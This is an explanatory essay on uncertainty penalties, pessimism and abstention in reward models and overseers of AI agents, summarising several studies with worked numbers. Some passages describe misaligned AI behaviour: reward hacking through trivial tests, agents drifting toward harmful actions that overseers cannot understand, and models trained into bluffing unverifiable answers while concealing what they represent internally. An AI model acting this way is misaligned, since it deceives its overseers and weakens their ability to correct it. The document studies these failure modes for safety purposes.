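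*RewardUQ* (2026) compared this method with two kinds of ensemble and a method that randomly switches off parts of the network. It ranked them by how often they were confidently right rather than confidently wrong about human preferences. The single layer did best in most but not all settings. The choice of starting model mattered more than the method, and models already trained to judge answers had an advantage. Larger starting models brought diminishing returns, which the study attributes to greater overconfidence.

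A different approach is to predict a range for each score. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) adjust these ranges on held-out examples so that they contain the true rating 90% of the time. To test the ranges, the researchers kept the half of the answers that each method was most confident about and measured R², the share of the variation in ratings that the predicted scores explain. On a dataset of helpfulness ratings, R² was 0.543 for their method, 0.527 for the best competing method, 0.395 for an ordinary ensemble and 0.357 for a random half of the answers. On a safety dataset, it was 0.985 for their method and 0.881 for the ordinary ensemble.

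These figures measure how well the method finds reliable scores among answers similar to its training data. The 90% guarantee depends on that similarity, and Pan and colleagues acknowledge that it may weaken as training changes the agent's answers. They say their method reduces reward hacking, but their reported experiments test only how well it predicts scores.

Their way of using the ranges also has a flaw, which their own example shows. The example has four answers to a request for a brief, practical tip. A good one scores 8, a padded one full of buzzwords scores 20, and the average of the four is 9, so training discourages the good answer and strongly reinforces the padded one. Because the padded answer's range is wide, Pan and colleagues shrink its influence to almost nothing. But their formula keeps the average at 9, so training still discourages the good answer. If they had lowered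 the padded answer's score to 4 instead, the average would have dropped to 5 and the good answer would have been three points above it. In this example, default pessimism would train the agent better than withholding the signal.

*RewardUQ* deliberately leaves out trained agents, so most of the evidence for uncertainty penalties during reinforcement learning still comes from the 2023 experiments, which used models that were tiny by current standards. The most direct test on answers unlike the training data is still Yu and colleagues' search over 512 answers. Penalizing unusual answers in that search reduced the loss of accuracy on hard reasoning tasks but did not prevent it.

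### Predicting future usefulness

All these models judge finished answers, whereas a foresight-based reward has to predict what an action will lead to. The closest match is a model that scores each step of a solution without seeing later steps. In *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained such a model on partial solutions to mathematics problems that include images. For each partial solution, the training data recorded how many of 16 attempts to finish it reached the right answer.

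These counts are noisy. A partial solution with a true success rate of 50% will produce anywhere from 5 to 11 successes about 92% of the time. Standard step-level models treat the observed share as exact. Li and colleagues' model instead predicts a success rate μ and a concentration κ, which is higher when the model is more confident in μ. The standard deviation of its estimate is

σ = √( μ(1 − μ) / (κ + 1) )

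A step with μ = 0.8 and κ = 3 has a σ of 0.2, so subtracting one standard deviation gives a score of 0.60. A step with μ = 0.7 and κ = 99 has a σ of about 0.05 and scores 0.65. The second step ranks higher despite its lower μ because its estimate is less uncertain.

Li and colleagues used their model to pick one of 16 solutions, lowering each solution's score according to its share of highly uncertain steps. Across four starting models, this raised average accuracy by 1.29 to 3.37 percentage points over a standard step-level model. The gain comes from both better training on the counts and the deduction for uncertainty, so it doesn't measure the effect of pessimism alone.

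This approach does help with foresight-based rewards, because it distinguishes risk with known odds from risk with unknown odds. A step known to succeed half the time can have a high κ and so a small penalty, while a step whose odds are unknown gets a larger penalty.

Shared errors, however, are harder to avoid when the models predict usefulness. A person can label a finished answer by reading it, but labels for future usefulness have to come from people's forecasts or from past outcomes. Five models trained on the forecasts of Go players might all rate Move 37 slightly below an ordinary move. Because the models would agree, the penalty for disagreement would be small, and the agent would still learn to avoid the move. Models trained on the outcomes of the same weak solver's attempts could all underrate a step that a stronger agent would know how to complete.

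Training on past outcomes can also lead every model to approve a hack. In the test-writing task, suppose that programs pass a set of trivial tests in 16 of 16 attempts and a set of thorough tests in 10 of 16. A model like Li and colleagues' might give the trivial tests μ = 0.99 and the thorough ones μ = 0.625, both with κ = 99. Subtracting one standard deviation lowers the trivial tests' score to 0.98 and the thorough tests' score to 0.58. The penalty slightly widens the hack's lead because past outcomes are good evidence that trivial tests are easy to pass.

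## When pessimism becomes imitation: results from learning on fixed data

Penalising uncertainty pushes an agent towards familiar behaviour. The strength of this effect can be calculated exactly in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed record of past actions and their results without trying anything itself. A hospital that derives treatment rules from old patient files is in this position, and so is an overseer who judges a new plan only by the record of earlier projects. The agent can do better than the people who produced the record if the penalty is moderate, but if it is very large, the agent copies whatever they did most often.

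### Two actions, one with 1,000 records and one with 10

The standard pessimistic rule scores each action by its lower confidence bound, a value that the action's true average reward is unlikely to fall below. For rewards between 0 and 1, Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, calculate it as

score(a) = r̂(a) − b(a), where b(a) = √( ln(2k/δ) / 2N(a) )

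Here r̂(a) is the average recorded reward of action a, N(a) is the number of times the record contains it, and k is the number of possible actions. With probability at least 1 − δ, every action's true average reward lies within the penalty b(a) of its recorded average. Quadrupling the number of records of an action halves its penalty.

Suppose a familiar action has 1,000 records with an average reward of 0.5, and a rare action has 10 records with an average of 0.7. With δ = 0.05, the penalties are 0.047 and 0.468 respectively. The familiar action scores 0.45 and the rare one 0.23, so the agent chooses the familiar action. The table shows how many records the rare action would need for the agent to choose it instead, if its average stayed the same.

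| Average reward of the rare action | Records needed |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 8 |
| 0.7 | 36 |
| 0.6 | 102 |
| 0.52 | 491 |
| 0.505 | 817 |

At an average of 0.7, another 26 records would be enough. But an action with fewer than eight records loses even if every recorded result was perfect. Small improvements need the most records, although many of them together may account for much of an agent's advantage over an expert. An action that is better by half a percentage point needs almost as many records as the familiar one.

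The agent has some reason to distrust ten records. If the reward is always 0 or 1, an action that succeeds half the time has a 17% chance of succeeding at least seven times in ten tries. The risk of being misled grows with the number of actions that have few records. In an example from Rashidinejad and colleagues, the best action always earns 0.5, while every other action earns 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. If ten of these worse actions each have one record, there is a 94% chance that at least one has a perfect average. An agent that chose the action with the highest average would then pick a worse action and earn 0.25 on average. The lower confidence bound avoids this mistake because its penalty for an action with one record is larger than the whole range of rewards.

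Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, repeat a short proof of what this caution guarantees. Assume that every action's true average lies within its margin b. The chosen action's true average is then at least its score, which is at least the score of any other action a. The score of a is at most 2b(a) below its true average, so the agent loses at most 2b(a) compared with always taking a. In the two-action example, this bound is 0.09 for the familiar action and 0.94 for the rare one. The rule therefore keeps the agent from doing much worse than well-recorded behaviour, but gives almost no assurance about how it compares with rarely recorded behaviour.

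### When the record comes from experts, and when it is mixed

Coverage is the extent to which a record contains the behaviour the agent should learn. Rashidinejad and colleagues measure it with a number C*. For each situation, they divide how often the best policy takes its action there by how often the record contains that action there, and C* is the largest of these ratios. A record of a perfect expert has C* = 1. When there is only one situation, C* is 1 divided by the best action's share of the record. If the rare action in the example is the best, C* is 101.

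The same rule can improve on the recorded behavior or imitate it, depending on the counts and the size of the penalty. Suppose a doctor chose treatment A 600 times, with an average result of 0.5, and treatment B 400 times, with an average of 0.6. With the same δ, A scores 0.44 and B scores 0.53, so the agent always chooses B and averages about 0.6, compared with 0.54 for the doctor's mixture. If the penalty were ten times larger, A would score −0.10 and B −0.14, and the agent would always choose A because the doctor chose it more often. With a large enough penalty, the rule always chooses the most frequent action in the record.

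Copying sometimes works better than the lower confidence bound. With one situation and C* below 2, the best action makes up more than half of the record, so choosing the most frequent action is almost always right. Rashidinejad and colleagues show that the expected loss from copying then falls exponentially with the number of records N, whereas the loss they guarantee for the lower confidence bound falls only in proportion to 1/√N. When C* exceeds 2, copying can fail completely, but the guarantee for the lower confidence bound still holds. They prove that no setting of the penalty is best in both cases.

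Pessimism does better when there are several situations, because a demonstrator can be right in most of them and consistently wrong in a few. With C* = 1.1, copying the most frequent action can leave an average loss of at least 0.1 however much data the agent has. The lower confidence bound's loss shrinks to zero as the data grow, in proportion to 1/N when the record is almost purely expert and to 1/√N when it is more mixed. No method can improve on these rates by more than logarithmic factors. For tasks with many steps, the proof doesn't show that the lower confidence bound is optimal when records are close to expert but not quite, though Rashidinejad and colleagues conjecture that it is.

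These results describe what happens with enough data, and the amount needed can be very large. In the version for several situations, the proof uses a penalty of √(2000 ln(2Sk/δ)/N(s, a)), where S is the number of situations and N(s, a) counts the records of action a in situation s. With 100 situations, two actions and δ = 0.05, this penalty stays above 1 until an action has about 18,000 records in one situation. Before then, the agent would copy any clear majority. A smaller constant would probably work in practice, but the theorem does not show that a pessimistic agent will soon improve on its demonstrator.

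Pessimism's pull toward recorded behaviour can even outweigh the reward. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that on many benchmark datasets, offline agents learned to perform well and safely from rewards that were zero everywhere, or the negatives of the true ones. It attributes this to pessimism, which gives an agent an incentive to stay where it has data, combined with records that mostly contain sensible behaviour. This is reassuring for an overseer whose scores may be wrong. But such an agent may also hardly respond to correct high scores for an unusual action, and staying close to a record of reckless behaviour would not make it safe.

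### Why the worst case does not favour pessimism

In the two-action example, an agent that compares plain averages chooses the rare action, and so does an optimistic agent, which adds the penalty to the average instead of subtracting it. The pessimist loses 0.4 by avoiding the rare action if its true value is 0.9, while the other two lose 0.4 by choosing it if its true value is 0.1.

Xiao and colleagues formalize this symmetry in a theorem about every rule of the form r̂(a) + α/√N(a). A negative α gives pessimism, a positive α gives optimism, and α = 0 compares plain averages. For a wide range of α, the worst-case expected loss is at most a constant times √(ln(k/δ)/n), where n is the number of records of the least-recorded action. No other method can improve on this by more than a logarithmic factor, so pessimistic, neutral and optimistic rules are all minimax optimal up to that factor.

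Comparing the rules on individual problems doesn't identify a best one either. Xiao and colleagues show that for any rule, there is a problem on which another minimax-optimal rule does better, and the ratio between their losses can grow without limit as the data accumulate. An overseer therefore needs to know something about the record or the stakes before choosing pessimism.

One reason to choose pessimism is that it works well if at least one good action is well recorded, and people who produce records usually do some sensible things. Optimism works well only if every worse action is well recorded, so that none looks promising by accident. Suppose five of ten actions, chosen at random, have unlimited records and the others have one record each. Pessimism then has the better guarantee for at least 251 of the 252 possible choices of five. With two actions, one of them well recorded, it has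 the better guarantee for one of the two possible choices. In simulations by Xiao and colleagues, pessimism beat both other rules on a share of problems that approached 100% as the number of actions grew.

They also compare each rule's loss with the difficulty of predicting the best action's value. By this standard pessimism is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, while the losses of the other two rules can be far larger. But the best action's value is easy to predict mainly when the record contains that action many times, so this argument for pessimism is little help in judging whether an action nobody has tried is the best one.

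The theorems treat a missed gain of 0.4 and a loss of 0.4 as equally bad, so they leave out the reason for pessimism that matters most for safety. An overseer has good reason to be pessimistic if trying an unfamiliar action could disable a monitoring system or destroy a laboratory, while rejecting it would only lose a modest improvement.

### From pessimism about rewards to an imitation loss

Language models rarely produce the same long answer twice, so counting records of each answer would be useless. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, instead apply pessimism to the reward function itself. They start with a dataset in which people chose between pairs of answers, and imagine an opponent who chooses a reward function r to make the language model look bad. The opponent pays a cost, L(r), for failing to explain people's choices. The model's policy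 π has to do as well as possible against this opponent:

max_π min_r { η [ E_π(r) − E_base(r) − β KL(π, π_ref) ] + L(r) }

E_π(r) and E_base(r) are the average rewards of the model's answers and of some baseline set of answers. Subtracting the baseline is necessary because people's choices only reveal differences between rewards. The KL term penalises moving away from π_ref, the model before this training, and η sets how strongly the opponent tries to lower the score.

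The derivation has four steps:

1. Under certain conditions, which linear reward models satisfy, the order of the maximum and the minimum does not matter. One can therefore fix r first and find the best policy for it.
2. That policy is π_r(a) = π_ref(a) e^(r(a)/β) / Z, where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Its average reward minus the KL penalty equals β ln Z, so the bracket becomes β ln Z − E_base(r).
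3. Rearranging the formula for π_r gives r(a) = β ln(π_r(a)/π_ref(a)) + β ln Z. Substituting this into the bracket cancels ln Z and leaves −β times the baseline answers' average of ln π_r(a), plus a constant.
4. The cost L(r) depends only on differences between rewards, so ln Z cancels there too. What remains is the loss used in direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that trains a model on people's choices without a separate reward model.

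The complete training loss is therefore

ηβ × average of −ln π(a) over the baseline answers + DPO loss

The first term is the ordinary imitation loss, which falls as the model gives the baseline answers more probability. The opponent can lower the reward of any answer the model favors over the baseline, so the model does best by staying close to the baseline. Liu and colleagues' experiments use the answers that people preferred as the baseline, so the model imitates only the better half of the record.

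An example with three answers illustrates the effect. Their true rewards are 1 for a, 0.5 for b and 0 for c, and the original model gives them probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1. The data contain one comparison, in which someone preferred a to b. DPO can reduce its loss to zero by training the model never to produce b, but the model can then divide the probability between a and c in any way, including equally. Adding the imitation term moves all the probability to a.

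That is the right result only because c happens to be bad. If c were a brilliant answer with a true reward of 2, the data would be the same and the model would still learn never to produce it. The added term doesn't help the model tell a bad unfamiliar answer from a good one.

Liu and colleagues set η to 0.005 in their experiments, so the imitation term was small at first. At the start of training, the DPO loss raises the probability of a preferred answer with a weight of 0.5β, while the imitation term does so with a weight of 0.005β, a hundredth as much. The DPO weight shrinks as the model learns to predict people's choices. The two weights are equal when the model is 99.5% confident about a comparison, so imitation matters most once the model has little left to learn from the data.

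They trained two models of about 7 billion parameters. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the new method's answers to those of plain DPO in 56% and 54% of 150 comparisons each. The standard error at a 50% rate is about 4 points for this sample size, so neither result is strong alone. Both models also scored higher than their DPO counterparts on two standard chat benchmarks, with gains of 0.10 and 0.23 points on the one that uses a ten-point scale. The models were small and the judge was another language model, but there is no sign in these results that this mild form of imitation made the models less capable at ordinary chat. The results are little evidence about rare and brilliant answers, which such benchmarks hardly test.

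Imitating preferred answers also depends on correct labels. If someone accidentally marks the worse answer as preferred, the imitation term trains the model to copy it. *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously* (2025) includes Liu and colleagues' method as a special case and also adjusts for wrong labels and excessive length.

### What coverage can and cannot fix in language models

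A penalty cannot recover information that is missing from the record. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove this for methods that choose among a language model's answers with an imperfect reward model. If the model gives the ideal answer with probability p, its coverage number is C = 1/p. Let ε be the reward model's typical error on the language model's own answers. For any method, there is a case in which it loses at least

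¼ √(C ε²)

compared with the ideal answer. With ε = 0.01, this minimum loss is 0.025 for an answer that the language model gives once in 100 tries, and 0.25 for one that it gives once in 10,000. The reason is that a reward model could be wrong by a full point about the rarer answer and still have a typical error of only 0.01. An overseer whose scores are accurate on average may therefore be badly wrong about a move as rare as Move 37.

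Huang and colleagues also show that pessimism guarantees the smallest loss that any method can in this setting, up to constant factors. On school mathematics problems, the performance of their pessimistic method levelled off as the number of candidates grew, while picking the highest-scoring answer led to the same kind of decline that Yu and colleagues found. Pessimism therefore makes good use of the limited information in a reward model, but the agent still misses some rare good answers.

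*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) shows that when training includes a KL penalty, an agent can use plain estimates of people's preferences and still learn as efficiently as the best known pessimistic and optimistic methods. This seems to make pessimism unnecessary. For rewards between 0 and 1, the best policy under a KL penalty of weight β multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor between e^(−1/β) and e^(1/β). The lower bound stops any answer from disappearing, so the agent keeps sampling all of them and correcting its estimates. The upper bound limits how much more likely an overrated answer can become.

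Liu and colleagues, however, say that DPO's KL penalty is not enough to prevent overoptimisation. The three-answer example explains much of the disagreement. If rewards cannot exceed 1, c's reward can at most equal a's. The KL penalty then keeps the ratio of c to a at its original 10 to 45, and c's probability stays below about 18%. DPO does not limit the implied rewards in this way, so c can reach 50% or more. The two papers also measure success differently. Wu and colleagues penalise distance from the original model, while Liu and colleagues measure only the true reward.

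The KL penalty itself favours familiar behaviour. With β = 1, an answer with an initial probability of 1 in 10,000 can rise to at most 2.7 in 10,000. For it to reach 50%, β has to fall to about 0.11. The factor e^(1/β), which multiplies the possible error in Wu and colleagues' guarantee, is then about 10,000. An agent does not need a separate uncertainty penalty here because its objective already keeps it close to its earlier behaviour.

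Pessimism can also leave the agent without an acceptable answer. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) describes a strict version that accepts an answer only if every reward function that fits the training data rates it as good. In one example, a new question has two candidate answers, and the data allow either one to be good and the other bad. Neither passes, so the result depends on how the method breaks ties. Dai's strict rule has the same problem when it rejects every action.

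### What decides how strong the pull is

Pessimism favours imitation because the agent is more uncertain about some actions than others. If two actions have the same number of records, their penalties are equal, so a pessimistic agent and an optimistic one both choose the action with the better average. An overseer who is equally unsure about every plan would therefore subtract the same amount from each score, which does not favour imitation.

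| Condition | Pull towards familiar actions | What the overseer can do |
|---|---|---|
| All actions have equally many records | None | Spread tests evenly |
| The rare action is much better and has some records | Weak | Add a few dozen tests |
| The rare action is slightly better | Strong | Add hundreds of tests or reduce the penalty |
| The penalty far exceeds the differences in average reward | Almost complete | Reduce the penalty |
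| The action resembles nothing in the record | Almost complete | Test it or find other evidence |

The overseer can't choose how good the rare action is, but it can set the penalty, exert some control over the data, and choose how to measure familiarity. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) defines coverage by the features of answers, much like the reward model that tracks which features its training comparisons have tested. By this measure, a new sorting program made of well-understood operations could count as familiar, but so could one that also deletes a log file, if the features don't include the deletion.

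Counting past cases also wastes the overseer's ability to recognise a good action it would not have thought of, because an action with no records gets the same score whether or not the overseer can see why it should work. That ability is how approval can take an agent beyond imitation. To use it, the overseer would have to lower its uncertainty when it understands why an action should work, as well as when it has seen the action succeed.

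Running more tests is often the most efficient way to weaken the pull toward imitation. In the two-action example, if the rare action turned out to be worthless, 26 more tests would lose 26 × 0.5 = 13 points compared with using the familiar one. If its true value is 0.7, switching to it gains 0.2 points per use and would make up that loss after 65 uses. An overseer who expects thousands of uses should usually run the tests. This calculation doesn't hold if a single test could do serious damage. The agent in Cohen and Hutter's theory could then let its mentor decide, but an agent with only a fixed record has no mentor.

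## Abstaining and asking for help

An overseer who cannot judge an unfamiliar action can leave it out of training or pass it to someone who knows more, as Cohen and Hutter's agent does with its mentor. If the overseer leaves such actions out, the agent can still drift back to familiar ones, and bad actions that nobody can understand go uncorrected. Asking an expert avoids both problems if the expert knows the answer and has time to give it.

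### What a missing score does in training

If the baseline is 4, recording "don't know" as a score of 0 gives the action a signal of −4, which amounts to default pessimism. Leaving the action out gives it a signal of 0.

The effect of that zero depends on how the agent chooses. In a softmax policy, the usual kind for a neural network, each action a has a number z(a), called its logit, and the probability of the action is

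π(a) = e^z(a) / Σ e^z(j), summed over all actions j

When the agent takes action a and receives reward r(a), a policy-gradient algorithm with learning rate η and baseline B adds η(r(a) − B)(1 − π(a)) to that action's logit and subtracts η(r(a) − B)π(j) from the logit of every other action j.

Let N be an action the overseer never scores. When the agent takes N, nothing changes. When it takes any other action, N's logit moves slightly too. Averaged over everything the agent might do,

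expected change in z(N) = −η π(N) Σ π(a)(r(a) − B), summed over the scored actions

If the baseline B is the average score of the scored actions, the sum is zero, and leaving N out has no effect on its logit on average. Counting missing scores as zeros when calculating B makes it too low, so N's logit falls even though N received no signal. A doubtful high score in the baseline does a different harm. In the example from Pan and colleagues, it made training discourage a good answer.

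N can become rarer even with the right baseline, because its probability also depends on the other logits. Suppose the agent starts out equally likely to choose N or either of two familiar actions, which score 6 and 2. The baseline is 4, so on average the better action's logit rises by as much as the worse one's falls. Once each has moved by 2, the agent chooses the better action 87% of the time, N 12% and the worse action 2%. N has lost almost two thirds of its share although no one has judged it. Its probability keeps falling, though more and more slowly, and even if N is worth 10, the agent has no way to learn that.

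Training may also reinforce rare actions less than common ones. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) examined GRPO, a common algorithm that compares each answer with the average for a group of answers to the same question. In a small test network, GRPO reinforced solutions more if they were already probable. On hard versions of the task, the network's chance of finding at least one correct solution in 32 tries fell during training. An extra reward for unlikely solutions fixed this, but an overseer can use that remedy only if it can tell which unlikely solutions are correct.

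### Why being hard to understand can pay

The table shows the training signal for three actions when the baseline is 4.

| True worth of the action | Overseer understands it | Overseer doesn't, and records 0 | Overseer doesn't, and leaves it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | +6 | −4 | 0 |
| 2 | −2 | −4 | 0 |
| −20 | −24 | −4 | 0 |

With a baseline of 4, an action that the overseer recognises as worth −20 gets a signal of −24. If the agent does the same thing in a way the overseer can't follow, the overseer abstains and the signal is 0. The agent therefore gets a higher signal for being opaque whenever its action is worth less than the baseline. The baseline also rises as the agent improves. When it reaches 8, even an action worth 6 gets a higher signal if the overseer can't understand it, 0 instead of −2.

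Recording a 0 limits this incentive to actions worth less than 0, but it also discourages the unfamiliar action worth 10. Abstention creates the opposite incentive for good actions, since the action worth 10 gets +6 if the overseer understands it and nothing otherwise.

Training can shift an agent towards obscure harmful actions without the agent intending it. Suppose a harmful action has a clear form and an obscure form, which start out equally common. If training lowers the clear form's logit by 3 and leaves the obscure form's logit unchanged, the obscure form becomes e³ ≈ 20 times as common as the clear one. The overseer will see far fewer recognisably harmful actions and may wrongly conclude that the agent has become much safer.

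Opacity pays even more if an answer that nobody can check earns a fixed reward. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied this with language models that had to say whether a short program was correct. A model that answered "buggy" had to supply an input on which the program failed, which a checker could test. A model that answered "correct" did not have to supply anything. It earned b for "correct", r for a valid failing input and 0 for an invalid one. On a buggy program, "correct" is therefore a bluff that always earns b, while an honest attempt earns r with probability p. If k of the n answers in a GRPO group are bluffs, the average signals are

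bluff: (n − k)/n × (b − pr)
honest attempt: k/n × (pr − b)

Training should therefore favour bluffing when b is greater than pr. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this prediction on code, logic puzzles and school mathematics, in seven combinations of task and model. Honesty had not collapsed by the end of any run that started with pr/b above 1. Some runs that started slightly below 1 also recovered, because practice raised the models' success rate. On one set of puzzles, all four runs at 0.95 became much less honest at first but ended between 68% and 85% honest. The researchers also tried rewarding honest answers at random, at the model's initial success rate, so that improving at the task did not increase the reward. Honesty then collapsed in all nine runs with pr/b below 1.

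The collapsed models still represented the difference between the two kinds of puzzle. A simple classifier, fitted to the model's internal activity on one set of puzzles before this training, could still separate them afterwards. An overseer who rewards unverifiable answers can therefore train a model to conceal something it still represents.

Raising the reward for checkable answers helps only up to a point. When pr/b was 3, the two code models recognised only 45% and 52% of correct programs as correct, down from 80% and 74% before training. What they learned from buggy programs had also changed how they judged correct ones. Training could similarly affect an action that an overseer leaves out, because a network does not store each action's logit separately.

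An overseer with access to an expert can remove the incentive without referring every obscure action. It could send a random tenth of them to the expert and multiply each of the expert's scores by ten. The harmful action would then get −240 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, which averages −24, the same as if the overseer had understood it. A good obscure action would get its +6 on average. Training would be noisier, and the correction would be only as accurate as the expert's scores.

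### An agent that learns to ask

In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021) tested whether an agent could work out for itself when to ask for help. The agent saw a picture and chose among eleven actions. Ten of the actions each named a digit, and earned a reward of 1 if the digit was right and 0 if it was wrong. The eleventh asked for help and always earned 0.25. During training, all the pictures were handwritten digits. The researchers then showed the agent pictures of letters or clothing, for which it had no experience of what any digit action would earn.

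An agent that relied on one learned reward model asked for help on fewer than 2% of the clothing pictures. It passed up the guaranteed reward of 0.25 for asking whenever the model predicted a higher reward for any one of the ten digits.

The researchers' k-of-N method uses many reward models, in this case an ensemble of 2,000 networks trained on the digits. In each of 100 rounds, the algorithm draws N of these models, scores the current policy under each, and improves the policy under the k models that give it the lowest scores. Setting k = 1 and N = 20 comes close to planning for the worst case, while k = N amounts to using the average. All the networks predict a reward of 0.25 for asking for help, but their predictions for naming a digit vary when the picture is odd. A cautious policy therefore asks for help, although nobody has told the agent that the help action is safe.

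The researchers ran the method in two ways, either preparing a separate policy for each picture or looking for one policy that did well on the whole collection. The table shows how often the most cautious setting, 1-of-20, asked for help.

| Pictures | Separate policy for each picture | One policy for all |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 2% | Almost never |
| Clothing | 89% | 29% |
| Letters | 68% | 6% |

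The appendix describes the single policy as asking about most letters, which is hard to reconcile with the 6% in the main text. The gap between the two columns can be explained by the difference between the worst case for an average over many pictures and the worst case for each picture. Suppose one reward model predicts that naming a digit will get a reward of 0 on the first picture and 1 on the second, and another predicts the reverse. Both models predict an average of 0.5 over the two pictures, so even the worst case is better than asking. For either picture alone, the worst case is 0 and the agent should ask. An overseer who checks only that a policy does well across a large batch may therefore get far fewer requests for help than one who wants protection on each action.

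Most of the letters that the 1-of-20 agent did not ask about, such as "o" and "s", resembled digits. The agent does not ask about an unfamiliar thing that it mistakes for a familiar one.

In another version of the task, help was sometimes unavailable, and a feature of the picture showed when. Higher digits brought a larger reward if right and a larger penalty if wrong. The reward was 10 for a correct 9 and 1 for a correct 0, and the penalty was 1.22 for a wrong 9 and 0.22 for a wrong 0. Asking brought a reward of 0.05 if help was available and a penalty of 1.22 if it wasn't. The cautious policies never asked when help was unavailable. They chose lower digits instead, which gave up the larger rewards but reduced the penalty for mistakes.

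An agent may also need to learn that asking for help is safe before it will ask. With only 1% of the training pictures, the more pessimistic agents asked no more often than the others, because their networks had not yet learned that asking always gives the same reward. With 10%, the more pessimistic agents again asked more often.

The experiment is a clear demonstration, but on a very simple problem. Each choice of a picture label ends the task, so the agent never has to foresee a chain of consequences. Another experiment used a small driving game in which obstacles, previously found only in the ditches, appeared on the road. The more cautious policies drove more slowly and hit fewer obstacles, but the agent already knew exactly how the car would move and was uncertain only about reward.

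### When asking is worth the cost

The 0.25 for help acts as a price. An agent that maximises its average reward should ask when its best guess is less than 25% likely to be right. This is a case of Chow's rule, which C. K. Chow published in 1970. If p is the probability that the best available answer is right, L is the cost of an error and c is the cost of asking, one should ask when

(1 − p) L > c

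If the penalty is 1 for an error and 0.2 for asking, the rule is to answer only when p, the probability of being correct, is above 0.8. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that a decision-maker only has to know whether p is above the threshold, so 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) allows c, the penalty for asking, to vary from case to case. An overseer could set it higher for questions that would take an expert longer.

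Chow's rule takes the probabilities as given, and *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) reports that the rule works poorly if those probabilities are badly wrong.

The same reasoning gives the value of an expert. The familiar action F is worth 5, and the unfamiliar action N is worth 10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. Without an expert, the overseer should choose N, for an average of 7. With an expert who can tell which case holds, it can choose N in the good case and F in the bad one, for an average of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 5 = 9.5. A single consultation is worth up to the difference, 2.5 points. If N's effect is the same every time and the agent will face the choice 1,000 times, one consultation is worth up to 2,500 points, which could justify weeks of an expert's time.

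The penalty for a mistake also affects how often a model learns to abstain. In their mathematics task, Bottman and Oblomkov gave a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. Their model was right 70.1% of the time when it answered, so by Chow's rule it should answer as long as λ is below 0.701/0.299 ≈ 2.3. In training, it still answered when λ was about 3, but almost always responded "I don't know" when λ was about 9. Developers who penalize an AI overseer's mistakes too heavily could likewise get one that abstains on actions it could usually judge.

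### How well agents and judges know when to ask

Chow's rule is easy to state, but an agent in an unfamiliar situation may not know how likely it is to be wrong. Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, built a benchmark called YRC-Bench to measure this. It covers 19 environments, including mazes, video games and robot-arm tasks. In each one, a novice agent has mastered the training tasks but then faces changed tasks, where a simulated expert can take over at any step. Each step under the expert's control costs

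α × the expert's average reward per step

When α = 1, an agent that always hands over control scores roughly zero. The benchmark combines results for several values of α between 0 and 1.

The novice never works with the expert during training, so Danesh and colleagues trained a weaker copy of the novice, had the real novice act as its expert on the training tasks, and chose the rule for asking that worked best in that simulation. They compared 23 methods. No method came first in more than three environments, and handing over control at random, with a well-chosen probability, beat more sophisticated methods in several. Methods based on the novice's own confidence clearly outperformed a detector of unusual situations in 10 environments. When the researchers trained a rule with direct access to the expert and the test tasks, it did substantially better in 10 environments, so better rules for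 asking do exist.

These privileged rules usually worked better when they had access to the situation itself than when they had access only to the novice's internal activity. Danesh and colleagues infer that an agent trained only to act alone doesn't develop a readily usable sense of when it needs help. Their experts are programs with a fixed penalty per step, so the benchmark provides little evidence about how a tired or busy human would respond.

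An overseer's problem is closer to that of a language model judging answers. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a fast reward model compares pairs of answers and measures how far each pair lies from its training data. Unfamiliar pairs go to DeepSeek-R1, a slower model that reasons before it answers. On one set of comparisons, the fast model alone was right 87.3% of the time. Sending the most uncertain 42.5% of pairs to DeepSeek-R1 raised accuracy to 91.6%. Sending the same number of pairs at random gave 89.1%, and sending every pair gave 92.3%.

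Xu and colleagues also used this system to train a language model. Each answer's training signal was its average advantage over the other answers to the same question, so a comparison that the judge called a tie added nothing. An overseer could likewise abstain on one comparison and still use the rest. On a benchmark of difficult open-ended requests, the model won 28.1% of comparisons when trained without the judge, 29.8% when the judge received 18.3% of training pairs, chosen by uncertainty, and 28.5% when it received about as many chosen at random. These results favour asking selectively, but the differences are small.

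A developer may want a limit on errors rather than a better average. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) had language models judge whether factual answers were correct. A judge that was unsure first searched the web, and abstained if it was still unsure. The researchers used labelled examples to set the thresholds for searching and abstaining, so that the error rate among the judge's verdicts should stay below a chosen target. The table shows the results for one judge, Qwen3-8B, on an easier and a harder set of questions.

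| Target error rate | Easier set: abstained | Easier set: verdicts wrong | Harder set: abstained | Harder set: verdicts wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 88% | 3% | 100% | 0% |
| 10% | 37% | 8% | 96% | 5% |
| 15% | 9% | 14% | 51% | 13% |
| 20% | 0% | 16% | 26% | 18% |

The judge met every target, but on the harder questions it could meet the strictest one only by giving almost no verdicts. At the 20% target, it abstained on 26% of the harder questions with web search and would have abstained on 95% without it. But an overseer of new actions would often have nothing to search for. Like the ranges that Pan and colleagues predict, the guarantee may weaken as training changes the agent's actions, so an overseer would have to keep collecting new labels.

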